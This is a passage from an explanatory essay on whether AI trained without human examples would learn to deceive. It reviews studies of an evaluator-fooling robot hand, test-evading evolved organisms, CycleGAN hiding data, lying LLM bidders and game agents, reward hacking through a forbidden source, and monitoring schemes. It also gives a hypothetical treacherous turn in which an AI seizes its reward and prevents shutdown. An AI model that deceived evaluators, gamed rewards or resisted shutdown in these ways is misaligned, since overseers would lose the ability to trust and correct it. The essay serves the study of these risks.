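| With the extra network | 11.4 | 7.5 |

For the street scenes, the program produced colour-coded maps of objects such as roads and cars. The original version could reconstruct a car perfectly even after labelling it as part building and part tree. Both changes reduced the hiding and slightly improved the maps.

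Bashkirova and colleagues report hidden signals in all three programs they tested. For the two besides CycleGAN, the evidence from this measure is clear only with aerial photographs, where the error rose by about 20. With street scenes it rose by 6.4 and 2.5, and the variation was larger than the increases. CycleGAN also seemed to hide information when it translated images of one animated actor into another, although neither kind of image was richer than the other. A lack of room for detail therefore can't be the whole explanation.

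### Error, overfitting or deception?

Errors or overfitting, in which a system adapts to accidental features of its training, fully explain some surprising results. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which neural networks evolved to eat food and avoid poison while ignoring almost everything they could sense. Food and poison had always appeared alternately, so the networks had learnt to alternate between eating and not eating. The researchers briefly misunderstood what the networks had learnt, but the networks didn't benefit from this, because they scored well by eating the right objects.

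Christiano and colleagues found a different kind of error when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learnt to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model was wrong about what counted as good play, but nothing was hidden, and a person who watched a whole rally could have corrected the error.

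Similar feedback would not have corrected the robot hand, because the evaluators thought it was succeeding. The robot kept hovering because of their error, which is enough for functional deception. Ofria's organisms did overfit to the test numbers, but that is how they came to mislead the test. CycleGAN can't have memorised the photograph with the dotted roof, because that photograph wasn't in its training data. The pattern in the map wasn't a meaningless artefact either, since disrupting it ruined the reconstruction.

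The sceptic's objection about intention is stronger, because there is no evidence that the robot represented what the evaluator believed, or that the organisms had any concept of a test. DeepMind (2020) classes the robot hand's behaviour as "specification gaming", in which a system meets its stated objective without achieving the intended result, and suggests inaccurate human feedback as a source of the problem. It also says that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator", which is accurate only in the functional sense.

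### How much a surprising story can show

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a system can mislead its evaluator without a human example of deception, but not how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues put out an open call to researchers, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Most of the anecdotes have nothing to do with misleading an evaluator. Nobody knows how many experiments the submissions were drawn from, so the rate of surprises can't be calculated. It would be 1% if 90 surprises came from 9,000 experiments, but 0.01% if they came from 900,000. Lehman and colleagues believe that surprises are common in digital evolution, and suggest a survey to measure how often researchers experience them.

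The stories come from people who worked on the experiments, which makes them more reliable than rumours, but some details have little support. For example, the collection cites only a personal communication for its claim that some of the Lausanne robots drove behind the food to hide their lights.

Collections of surprising results could also make such behaviour seem rarer than it is. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers often treat these results as bugs, fix them and leave them out of their papers. Researchers also can't report a problem they haven't noticed. Ofria noticed because replication rates rose in the main environment, and Chu and colleagues because the reconstructions contained details missing from the maps. If a system misled its evaluator without such a clue, its developers would probably record the result as a success.

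## Language-model agents: human text plus pressure to win

Large language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, so agents built on them cannot show whether deception arises without human examples. They can help answer the narrower question of whether competition or reward makes a model mislead others more than imitation alone would. Experiments with Facebook's 2017 negotiation agents could have answered it, but nobody published the necessary comparison. Three studies from 2026 come closer to an answer.

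The survey *AI Deception* sorts the sources of deception into levels, with imitation of training data at the lowest and badly specified rewards at the next. In a language model the two are hard to separate. Suppose a model makes false claims in 10% of its sales pitches, and in 30% after training that rewards sales, with nothing else changed. The reward caused the increase, but the model may have been able to produce those claims only because its training text included thousands of misleading advertisements. To measure the effect of the advertisements, researchers would have to vary the text as well as the reward.

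### Bidding for a contract

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while a senior developer needs only 10 days but charges $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, so both have a reason to lie.

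Another model plays the client and picks a winner based on what the bidders say. An auditor, also a language model, compares each statement with the bidder's true profile and counts the false claims. Two human experts who checked 50 sessions mostly agreed with the auditor.

Deception was very common from the start. When the instructions told agents to persuade the client and didn't mention deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of their single-message bids. When the instructions allowed deception, they did so in 90% to 98%.

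Ying and colleagues then let the agents "evolve". After a five-round session, an agent reads the record of what it and its competitor said and who won. It writes an analysis of why it won or lost, then rewrites its own instructions. The model's weights stay the same.

Reflection is a deliberate edit by one agent, unlike the random changes and selection that shaped the Lausanne robots, and no selection step removes edits that make the agent worse. A model considering how to win more contracts can also draw on human writing about selling and negotiating, so reflection gives human text a second way to influence the result. One agent excused its misleading statements as "bluffing", which it called standard practice in bargaining.

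Each agent revised its instructions only once, so the study doesn't provide rates over many generations. The table shows the average of the six models' published figures for the case where the instructions didn't mention deception.

| Measure | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Share of turns with a false claim | 48% | 63% |
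| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |

The first two measures had little room to rise or rose only slightly. The third rose more but is hard to interpret. The "before" figures match those for single-message bidding, where each bidder has one turn, so the share of turns with a false claim should equal the share of sessions with a false claim, but they are 48% and 88%, respectively.

The win rates in single-message bidding are also puzzlingly low. The client has instructions to name one of two bidders, so bidders should win half the time on average, but no model won more than 12% of contracts in either position. Wins rose more than sixfold after the revision while false claims rose by about a tenth, so the agents may have become more persuasive in other ways.

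Ying and colleagues also compared three paths. On the neutral path, agents reflected without guidance. On the honesty-guided path, they read that being caught in a lie would ruin their reputation. On the deception-guided path, they read that winning mattered more than ethics. The comparison used three models and ten scenarios. The instructions allowed deception on every path, including the neutral one, so the comparison can't show that agents drift towards deception when nobody has suggested it.

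Agents on the honesty-guided path still made many false claims. Only about 40% of turns contained them, and one model, Gemini, won every contract. But Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 on the neutral path and 5.5 for Kimi on the deception-guided path. Ying and colleagues interpret the high number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires. But they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims, so these agents made more of them in fewer turns.

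They conclude that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that no rare alternative can beat once most of a population uses it. A single revision by one agent can't test this, because a test would have to follow a population of deceptive bidders and a few honest newcomers over many generations.

The study gives good evidence that the false claims weren't simple errors. The models had the true profile, and when agents on the neutral path reviewed their own statements, they identified every one that the auditor had marked as deceptive.

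### Broken announcements in a game of scarce resources

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied 20 agents, all running on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Each agent has industry and an army, and all draw on a shared biosphere. If they use it up, everyone loses. An agent can attack one neighbour per turn, and if the attacker has the larger army, it seizes some of the neighbour's industry. An agent can also announce whom it will attack next turn, or that it won't attack anyone.

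The researchers matched about 18,700 announcements with what the agents did a turn later. The instructions explicitly allowed lying in some runs and didn't mention it in the others, which is weaker than forbidding it.

| Type | Announcement | Next turn | Lying not mentioned | Lying allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Attack | No attack | About 26% | About 30% |
| Diversion | Attack on one neighbour | Attack on another | 17% | 34% |
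| Backstab | No attack | Attack | 2% or less | 2% or less |
| All false announcements | | | 44% | 65% |

The figures for bluffs are what remains after subtracting the other two types from the total.

A false announcement in this count isn't always a lie, because the agent may have changed its plan. Suppose an agent with an army of 8 announces an attack on a neighbour with an army of 5. By the next turn the neighbour has built its army up to 9, so the agent calls off the attack because it would fail, and the count records a bluff. If a different neighbour had just lost its army in another fight, the agent might attack that one instead, and the count would record a diversion. Cicero's broken promises raised the same problem.

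Here too, a record of what each agent intended when it announced its move would separate lies from changed plans. Without one, 44% is an upper limit on how often agents lied about their next move.

The rise to 65% is better evidence of lying, because changes of plan should occur in both conditions and the instructions differed only in the permission to lie. Agents permitted to lie also fought slightly more, which may have disrupted more plans, but probably not enough to double the rate of diversion. However, the comparison measures the effect of a sentence in the instructions. The agents didn't learn during the game, so it doesn't show what reward would have taught them.

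It is also unclear whether false announcements helped the agents that made them. Survival was higher when lying was allowed, at 40% compared with 26% in runs without information about reputation. But all agents in a run had the same permission, so the figures don't show whether agents that lied more did better than their neighbours.

Bhandary and colleagues suggest that the agents avoided backstabbing because they feared retaliation or had absorbed game theory from their training text. But the figure may be low simply because it is a share of all announcements, and agents that seldom promise peace have few promises to break. When agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been, backstabbing became even rarer, though the overall rate of false announcements hardly changed. This would make sense if many false announcements were plans that agents later changed, since concern for reputation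 wouldn't prevent those.

### Raters who see only part of the work

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on tasks where raters judge mainly the final result. An agent could score well without doing the work properly, like the robot hand that only appeared to grasp.

The clearest change came in a task where the agents searched for answers and had access to a forbidden source that contained the correct ones. Each of the three models used this source less than 1% of the time before reward training and almost every time afterwards. Their human training text was the same before and after, so the reward must have caused the change.

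The trained agents passed off the forbidden source's answers as ordinary search results only 5% to 15% of the time. Most of this behaviour was therefore cheating that the score didn't penalise, rather than lying about how they had found the answer.

Li and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that reward training pushed deception to nearly 100% in all three tasks. In a role-playing task where agents had to explain their own past misconduct to a user, the models deceived the user 69% to 88% of the time before training. After training, the rate rose slightly for one model and fell for the other two, in one case from 69% to 31%. In a shopping task, agents used forbidden tools more than once per attempt on average before training and about once afterwards.

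The researchers then redesigned the evaluation so that a monitor model inspected the full record of what an agent had done and reported any deception. A second model checked these reports, and the agent lost reward for each confirmed report. Forbidden tool use fell to almost zero in the search and shopping tasks, and deception in the role-playing task fell to 6% to 9%. The agents also answered 38% to 47% of the search questions correctly without cheating, compared with 16% to 33% before any of this training.

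When the monitor saw the whole record but stayed fixed, two of the three models went on using the forbidden source almost every time. In the redesigned version the monitor kept learning, as did Blumenkamp and Prorok's cooperative robots, which recovered once they could adapt to false messages.

### What each study holds fixed

| Study | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Model weights and scenarios | The agent's written instructions, including whether they allow deception |
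| Bhandary and colleagues | Model weights and the rules of the game | Permission to lie, and what agents can find out about one another |
| Li and colleagues | Starting model and tasks | Reward training, then what the evaluation penalises |

Only the last of these studies changes a model's weights through reward, so it provides the best evidence of the three about what reward adds. The other two show how an already trained model responds to instructions and competition. Neither includes a version of its task in which agents had nothing to gain by misleading anyone, so even the effect of competition is uncertain.

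The human text stays the same in all three. Developers had already trained these models to follow instructions and be helpful, often using reward, so the "before" condition reflects that training as well as human text. A model that lies at the start of an experiment may have learnt to do so from the human text or from the later training.

### Other tests of reward

Further studies have started from one model and changed what training rewards, with mixed results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience, with instructions to stay truthful. They then trained the models on the messages that the audience preferred.

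Harm trended upward in nine of ten comparisons, but many of the increases were small. The comparisons were averaged or reported by model and training method for each kind of harm.

For one model, Qwen, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or about five more pitches in a thousand. The largest relative rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing false information rose 189%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. For the other model, Llama, that share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

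The sales figures also aren't evidence that misrepresentation won customers. After the training that raised its misrepresentation rate to 1.43%, Qwen's pitches won 50.1% of comparisons with the untrained version's, which is practically a tie. The same method gave Llama a clear advantage, at 56.3%, while its misrepresentation rate rose only from 2.28% to 2.41%.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a test that rules out ignorance more carefully. A model plays a customer-service agent and first answers a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund. Its conversation with the customer counts only if it answers correctly. The instructions then give it a business reason to deny the refund, without telling it to lie.

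Among 18 models, the rate of lying ranged from zero for three of them to just over 50% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All were trained on enormous amounts of human text, so exposure to human deception doesn't by itself determine how often a model lies. The comparison can't show which part of their training made the difference. In further training of some smaller models, rewarding honesty reduced lying, but rewarding outcomes that favoured the company didn't clearly increase it. This small experiment is evidence against the idea that any reward for winning will make a language model lie more.

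*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) helps explain why results might differ. In its experiments, a model can attempt a problem honestly, which earns *r* if the attempt is valid, or bluff, which earns *b*. If honest attempts are valid with probability *p*, honesty pays better when

*pr* > *b*, or *p* > *b*/*r*.

The researchers first trained two copies of one model with a large reward for honest attempts. One copy earned the reward only for valid attempts, and its success rate reached 87%. The other received the reward at random, with the same expected total, and its success rate stayed at about 76%. Both copies were almost always honest at this stage. The researchers then reduced the reward for honest attempts so that *b*/*r* was 0.81, and gave it to both copies only for valid attempts.

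The more skilled copy stayed 89% to 99% honest. The less skilled copy began to bluff, and within 80 steps bluffs made up 57% of its answers on one class of problems. Both copies had trained on the same text and now had the same reward rules, but honesty earned more reward than bluffing only for the copy that had become good at the task.

### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have varied the amount of human text a model learns from while keeping the same reward for misleading others. Such an experiment would need at least four measurements, illustrated below with invented numbers.

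| Human text | False claims before competitive training | False claims after it |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 5% | 6% |
| A lot | 10% | 30% |

These results would mean that reward increases deception mainly when a model has plenty of human text to draw on. If the model with little text had risen to 25% instead, reward would have added 20 points in both cases, so the amount of text would not have changed the effect of reward.

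Parts of this design already exist. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on models trained on text that either left out discussion of misaligned AI or included added, invented documents about well-behaved AI. Adding documents improved behaviour more than removal alone. The study varied the kind of text rather than the amount, and the models didn't then compete for a reward that favoured deception.

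*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that researchers can hold the reward side constant by training two versions of a model, taken from different stages of its training on text, on exactly the same recorded attempts and rewards. One version improved by 13.7 percentage points and the other by 2.9, so the text a model was trained on can strongly affect what it learns from a reward. The study measured the models' ability but not their honesty.

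A version with no human text would be much harder to run. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) describes four attempts to train a language model from a random start by rewarding it for communicating successfully. Even when the model had some practice at predicting human text, the reward never rose and the output soon became nonsense. Trial and error works only if some attempts succeed, and a model that picks words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 would produce a given five-word sentence about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

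Removing only the deceptive passages from the text would avoid this problem, because the model could still learn to write. But, like the Facebook negotiators, it would also learn a language that listeners already trust.

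## What the cases show about training without human examples

Evolved robots, poker programs and a simulated robot hand all misled others without a human deceiver to copy. If this was deception and really arose without human examples, it refutes the claim that AI trained without imitating humans would not deceive. Because the claim is universal, one genuine case would be enough, even in a small system. Predicting what much more capable AI would do also requires assuming that the conditions behind these cases would recur when a company such as Ineffable Intelligence trains a general system by trial and error, and the evidence for that is weaker.

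### A test for belief and intention

Most of the cases meet the standard for functional deception, which asks only whether misleading a receiver pays. Intentional deception is harder to establish because it depends on why an agent acts. Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a definition in 2023 that approaches this by asking what the agent would do if circumstances were different. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it in three steps:

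1. An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed it to be false.
2. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to switch.
3. A sender deceives a receiver about something if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the thing in question, and the sender doesn't believe it.

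The first example is a war game. An army is strong nine times out of ten. It knows its own strength and chooses to defend or retreat. Its opponent sees only this choice and wants to attack if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 more for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

| What a weak army does | Points if the other side attacks armies that retreat | Points if the other side never attacks |
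|---|---|---|
| Defends | 2 | 2 |
| Retreats | 1 | 3 |

The other side does best to attack only armies that retreat, so a weak army should defend. The other side then holds back. It counts as believing that the army is strong, because it would also hold back if it had seen a strong army but would attack an army that it knew was weak. The last column shows that the weak army defends in order to prevent an attack, because it would retreat and collect 3 points if no attack were coming. The army defends whether it is strong or weak, so it doesn't believe that it is strong, and all the conditions for deception hold.

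Kuhn's three-card poker gives a similar result. Suppose player one bets a jack and player two folds a queen. Player two would also have folded if it had seen a king, and would have called if it had seen the jack, so it falsely believes that player one has a king. If player two were going to give up the pot anyway, player one would have no reason to risk another chip. Player one therefore bets in order to cause the fold. Only some bluffs deceive anyone in this sense. Player two has a king half the time, and calls with a third of its queens, so the share of bluffs with a jack that succeed is

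½ × 2/3 = 1/3.

At exact equilibrium, betting and checking a jack both lose one chip on average, so a player who compares only those two actions has no reason to prefer the bluff. But a program that is still learning does have a reason, because how often it bluffs depends on how often its opponent folds, which is the kind of dependence the definition requires.

It is less certain that DeepNash intended to deceive with its Stratego bluff. When its scout chased an 8, the human player led the scout towards a spy, which makes sense if the scout was a 10. A player who knew it was a scout would have captured it with the 8, so the human's behaviour shows a false belief about as clearly as behaviour can. Perolat and colleagues published no test of DeepNash's intention, which would have required checking whether it still chased the 8 when the human's response was fixed in advance.

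The Lausanne robot fits the definition worst. Sahbane and colleagues apply it only to agents, meaning systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A robot's thirty weights don't change during its lifetime, so a robot that turns off its light at food would do so even if every other robot were blind. Evolution does adapt, and it selected more strongly against lighting up near food when other robots followed the light, although the correlation was weak. The lineage arguably passes the test that the individual robot fails, but a lineage isn't an agent in the ordinary sense, so it is safer to call the robots' behaviour functional.

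Some readers will find this definition of intention too broad, since a card-playing program with no concept of belief can satisfy it. The definition also requires only that the sender intended the receiver's decision, not the false belief. If intention requires a plan about what someone else thinks, the poker bluff is also only functional deception. That matters for whether we should blame a program, but makes little difference to the person it misleads. Leaving out human data would make AI trustworthy only if it prevented functional deception as well as intentional deception.

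### Bluffs that the rules allow

Poker players agree to let one another bluff, so a player who loses a pot to a bluff has no complaint, unlike a customer who loses money to a false description of a used car. On this view, Pluribus and DeepNash were playing properly, and calling them deceptive confuses bluffing in a game with a breach of trust.

The objection is right about blame but wrong about what the word means. Sahbane and colleagues start from a philosophical definition in which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. The definition makes no exception for games, and a poker player who says "you fooled me" is using the word normally. As with punching someone, consent changes whether deceiving them is wrong, but not whether it counts as deception.

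Deception also appears where no rule or understanding between the parties allows it. Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent sent false messages to teammates that had learnt to rely on honest ones. Ofria's organisms stopped replicating during a test of how fast they replicated.

People who bluff at cards usually don't lie to their bank, because they have learnt that the two situations differ. A program that learns from scratch receives a list of legal moves and a score. The list includes both bluffs and honest bets, and nothing in it marks bluffing as unacceptable elsewhere. The program can't learn this difference from its training unless the designers penalise deception in the score. This argument is about what the training contains, and it doesn't show that a poker program would mislead anyone outside the game.

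### What people supplied

People influenced every experiment here. They wrote the rules of poker, built a food source too small for ten robots, and gave the robots lights. A sceptic might say that the deception came from people because they created the opportunity for it.

But an opportunity is different from an example. An exam without a supervisor gives pupils a chance to cheat without showing them how. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, provide a way to make the difference exact. They found that the spread of a trait during reinforcement learning follows the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. Let *s* measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let *ω* be the factor by which one training step changes that output's probability. If each output's trait stays the same, the average level of the trait changes by

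Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

the covariance between the two. For a trait that is either present or absent, this simplifies to *p*(*ω*₁ − 1), where *p* is the share of outputs with the trait and *ω*₁ is the average factor for those outputs.

Suppose 10% of robots go dark near food, and selection makes such robots 1.5 times as common in the next generation. Their share then rises to 15%. If no robot goes dark near food, the share stays at zero however much going dark would help, at least until a mutation produces a robot that does. Soubki and colleagues observed the same limit in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, where a trait linked to reward could not spread if no response showed it.

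A learner must deceive at least occasionally before reward can strengthen the behaviour. Human examples can supply that initial deception, but so can random actions. The first Lausanne robots lit up at random, so some had their lights off near the food. A poker player that acts at random bets half the time it holds a jack, so it sometimes bluffs. The designers limited which kinds of deception a learner could discover by choosing its available actions, but they didn't have to demonstrate any of them.

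The objection is strong for the red soldiers that Aitchison and colleagues rewarded for misleading others. It is weaker for the Q-network in Leduc hold'em, whose only reward was chips. It is weakest for Ofria's experiment, because he was trying to prevent his organisms from gaining speed and did not want them to pass the test by slowing down.

This objection is also a weak defense of the original claim. AI trained without human examples will still have a score that people chose and act through channels that people built. If deception comes from these, leaving out human examples does not remove its source.

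### A copied habit or a tactic

An agent might mislead others because it reproduces something in its training data or because misleading them has earned it more reward, and these two explanations lead to different predictions.

| | Deception as a copied habit | Deception as a tactic |
|---|---|---|
| How often it occurs | About as often as in similar situations in the training data | More often as the payoff rises |
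| What happens when it stops paying | It continues until further training removes it | It fades as the agent keeps learning |
| Without human examples | It doesn't appear | It can appear wherever it pays and the learner can find it |
| What form it takes | It resembles human deception | It may include methods that people avoid |
| What reduces it | Removing deceptive examples | Changing the payoff or what the evaluator can see |

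The systems that learnt from scratch fit the second column much better. The Lausanne robots signalled more honestly when they were more closely related. Blumenkamp and Prorok's agent stopped sending harmful messages when it had no competitors, and Stratego players said that Ataraxos used bluffs most people would consider too risky. A fixed habit of misleading others would not explain any of these results.

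Sahbane and colleagues tested the effect of payoffs directly in their war game by training the army with a simple form of reinforcement learning against an opponent whose policy stayed fixed. With ordinary training, the army learnt to defend even when weak. The researchers then removed the effect of the army's action on the opponent during training, so the army scored only for doing what suited its strength. It learnt to retreat when weak, although it had the same actions available.

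Removing all influence on the receiver isn't generally practical. In a second game, a sender saw one of three numbers and a receiver had to guess it from the sender's report. The sender usually scored when the guess was right, but one time in ten it could score more by causing a wrong guess. With its influence removed, the sender had nothing to learn from, because its score depended entirely on the receiver. Sahbane and colleagues got better results by checking each candidate policy for deception and keeping the best honest one. Their method worked in both games, but it needs an honest policy to start from and checks every possible situation, which would be hard in larger games.

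Among the language models, Ying and colleagues' bidding agents seem to have picked up their tendency to make false claims in earlier training, while Li and colleagues' models learned from reward training to use a forbidden source of answers. Removing deceptive passages from the training text might reduce the false claims, but it would not change the incentive to use the forbidden source.

A third possibility is what Soubki and colleagues call trait hitchhiking. A trait can spread because it accompanies successful behaviour, even if it contributes nothing to the success. In their simulation, the reward depended on the hidden quality of each response, and they gave some responses an unrelated label. Training made the label more common when it was more common among good responses, and rarer when it was more common among bad ones.

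Soubki and colleagues also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer from another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured how much wrong suggestions swayed the model, and the Price equation closely predicted how their influence changed during training.

Deception could hitchhike on negotiating skill in the same way. If skilled negotiators in a collection of human dialogues happened to lie more often, a model rewarded for negotiating well might become less honest even if the lies didn't help it. A rise in deception during reward training therefore doesn't by itself show that deception increases reward. To test that, researchers have to change how much deception helps, as Blumenkamp and Prorok did when they moved their agent away from its competitors.

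### From chosen games to capable systems

Researchers choose poker to study bluffing and Avalon to study hidden identities, so their results can't show how common deception would be in AI systems generally. Poker experiments provide some evidence of how often training finds a deceptive tactic when one is useful, but not of how many tasks reward deception. Suppose that misleading someone would help in 20% of the tasks an AI system performs, and that training finds a way to do it in half of those. The system would then learn to deceive in 10% of its tasks. If misleading someone helped in only 2% of tasks, the figure would be 1%.

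Training doesn't always produce deception, even when deception should benefit the agents. In Rescue the General, the red soldiers without a bonus didn't learn to disguise themselves, and in Lowe and colleagues' task, whether agents concealed a landmark depended on the learning algorithm. Studies that don't find deception are also harder to publish than those that do, so training may produce deception less often than the published cases suggest.

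The honest outcomes show that reward training doesn't always produce liars. Hanabi players gained nothing from misleading their partners, related robots usually revealed where the food was, and the sender in Calvano and colleagues' simulation communicated well when its interests matched the receiver's. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that balance several objectives. If a process copies agents according to their behaviour, the trade-offs that persist are those the environment rewards. The paper's evidence comes from a mathematical model and small neural networks, which don't establish that deployed language models work the same way.

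How people score a capable system's work largely determines whether it would face the same incentives as a poker player. A designer can avoid making the system compete directly with others, but every system trained by reward has an evaluator it might mislead, as the robot hand did. Such cases may become more common as AI takes on work that people find hard to check.

Another reason for doubt is that the agents were narrow. Pluribus can bluff only at poker, and nobody tested whether a poker program, a Stratego program or a Lausanne robot would mislead anyone in a different task. An agent that learns a deceptive tactic in one game might not use it in another, even if the second game also rewarded deception.

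Research on what agents carry over from one task to another gives only indirect evidence. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They note that agents often pursue unintended goals in new settings, and identify salient features as one cause. If something similar holds for deception, an agent that learnt to hide from red robots might also hide from red boxes, but not from a blue robot that posed the same threat. However, Brown and Young didn't test whether misleading behaviour carried over.

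Language models provide clearer evidence of transfer. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding models only for persuading others made them use misaligned strategies much more often. One model also used these strategies more often in other persuasion tasks, such as showing a house and giving nutrition advice. A larger model also became more misaligned under this reward, but it balanced persuasiveness and alignment better when the researchers improved its starting behaviour and penalised misaligned strategies.

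Good behaviour can also carry over. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded language models for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations, including some in health and education. The models then did better on most of the team's alignment tests. In both studies, though, the models already had a common language for describing very different tasks. An agent that has learnt only from coloured lights or card games may find it much harder to recognise that two situations are alike.

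### What more varied training favours

Training on many different tasks could make narrowness less of an obstacle. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They tested it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

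Suppose a system has 1,000 practice attempts. If it uses them all on one task, a trick that works only in that task can be practiced up to 1,000 times. If it spreads them evenly over 100 tasks, the same trick can be practiced at most 10 times, while a strategy that works in every task can still benefit from all 1,000 attempts. Betting with a jack is useful in only a few card games, but working out what an evaluator checks, and satisfying the check, could be useful in every task that has an evaluator.

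*Physics of RL*, an informal post, develops this idea in a toy model. In each environment, a system can either reason about how to get reward or use a skill specific to that environment. It gets better at whichever approach it uses more, and some of what it learns carries over to similar environments. With only one environment, the system can end up relying on reasoning about reward if that approach starts out more effective or improves faster. This happens more often as the number of environments grows, provided that reasoning about reward is more effective on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills.

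In the model, the less likely a system is to reason about reward at first, the more varied its training has to be before this reasoning takes over. The relationship between the starting probability and the number of environments needed is roughly a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales. For instance, if a starting probability 100 times lower required 10 times as many environments, one 10,000 times lower would require 100 times as many.

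A language model has read about tests, graders and rewards, so it may reason about them from the beginning. An agent that starts with random behaviour has no such concepts. Leaving out human text could therefore delay reward-seeking, although in the toy model sufficiently varied training would still produce it. Soubki and colleagues' equation requires the starting probability of reward-seeking to be above zero. A system that learns from scratch would first have to develop some representation of its reward, and neither the toy model nor the Stratego programs show that it would.

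The toy model also assumes that reasoning about reward and learning specific skills don't help each other, which its author calls unrealistic. One commenter points out that arithmetic also works in many environments but is harmless, so a strategy can be generally useful without being dangerous. The author acknowledges that a reward-seeking system might behave well in new situations. Reward-seeking would lead to deception only where a misleading result scores better than an honest one.

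Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It suggests that some training methods could make well-aligned motivations almost as successful. One such method is inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a model for an undesirable behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it when nobody asks.

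### Should AI learn from people at all?

Silver and Sutton's "era of experience", as Amii describes it, would take AI beyond learning solely from human data. AlphaGo's 37th move supports the idea that a system can go beyond human knowledge by learning from experience. Silver and Sutton also suggest that this kind of learning might make AI safer, which is plausible for some kinds of harm. For example, a household robot that breaks a cup can observe the result and learn to hold the next one more carefully.

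Deception is harder to correct this way, because successful deception hides the evidence that something has gone wrong. If the robot hides the broken cup and its owner gives it a good rating, the robot learns to hide cups. More experience would help only if the owner found out and the robot's reward fell as a result.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also expects powerful AI to differ from today's language models, but sees this as a danger. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) attributes human intelligence largely to a learning algorithm, in and around the cortex, that is more powerful than language models. The main threat his research addresses is AI based on such an algorithm. In a 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes argued that their proposal does not solve the technical problem of aligning such systems.

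A comment on *Physics of RL* uses the example of an AI rewarded based on a user's heart rate, sleep and number of steps to illustrate the difficulty. The AI is meant to suggest suitable exercise and encourage the user. A powerful AI could also get high reward by forcing the user to exercise constantly and preventing anyone from switching it off, or by taking control of the reward signal and setting it as high as possible. The commenter describes versions of both failures in which the AI plans ahead and carries out a "treacherous turn", appearing cooperative until people can no longer stop it. The AI would not need to have read about treachery to do this, but it would need far more foresight than any of the game-playing programs have.

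Bengio and colleagues propose a different response in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They consider both imitation and reward possible sources of deception, so they don't think removing only one is enough. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would not act as an agent. Its training objective would not depend on its interactions with the world, and its operators could restrict it to hypothetical questions. Such a system would have less reason to influence the person who checks its answers, because doing so would bring it no reward. Silver and Sutton, by contrast, would leave out much of the human data but keep the reward, which produced misleading behaviour in poker programs and the robot hand.

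Human data can teach AI to deceive, but it may also make AI more honest. People's writing contains lies, along with a great deal of ordinary cooperation and many objections to lying. When language models played Liar's Poker, they bluffed less than Solly. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding documents about well-behaved AI improved models' behaviour.

It is less clear how long this influence lasts. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies how a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning affect what it learns from reward. It describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which an early advantage for one kind of behaviour can grow. A model that is mostly honest at first gets more practice at solving problems honestly, which may make honesty more successful. This is consistent with *Honesty Is a Race*, in which a more skilled copy of a model stayed honest under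 rewards that led a less skilled copy to bluff.

However, an honest start may only buy time if deception consistently earns more. Suppose a model deceives in one attempt out of ten, so the odds of deception are 1 to 9, and each round of training multiplies these odds by 1.2. After 12 rounds,

1.2¹² / 9 ≈ 1,

and the model deceives about half the time. If it had begun by deceiving in one attempt out of a hundred, reaching the same point would have taken about 25 rounds. Making the model ten times more honest at the start would have roughly doubled the time, while removing the extra reward for deception would have stopped the increase altogether.
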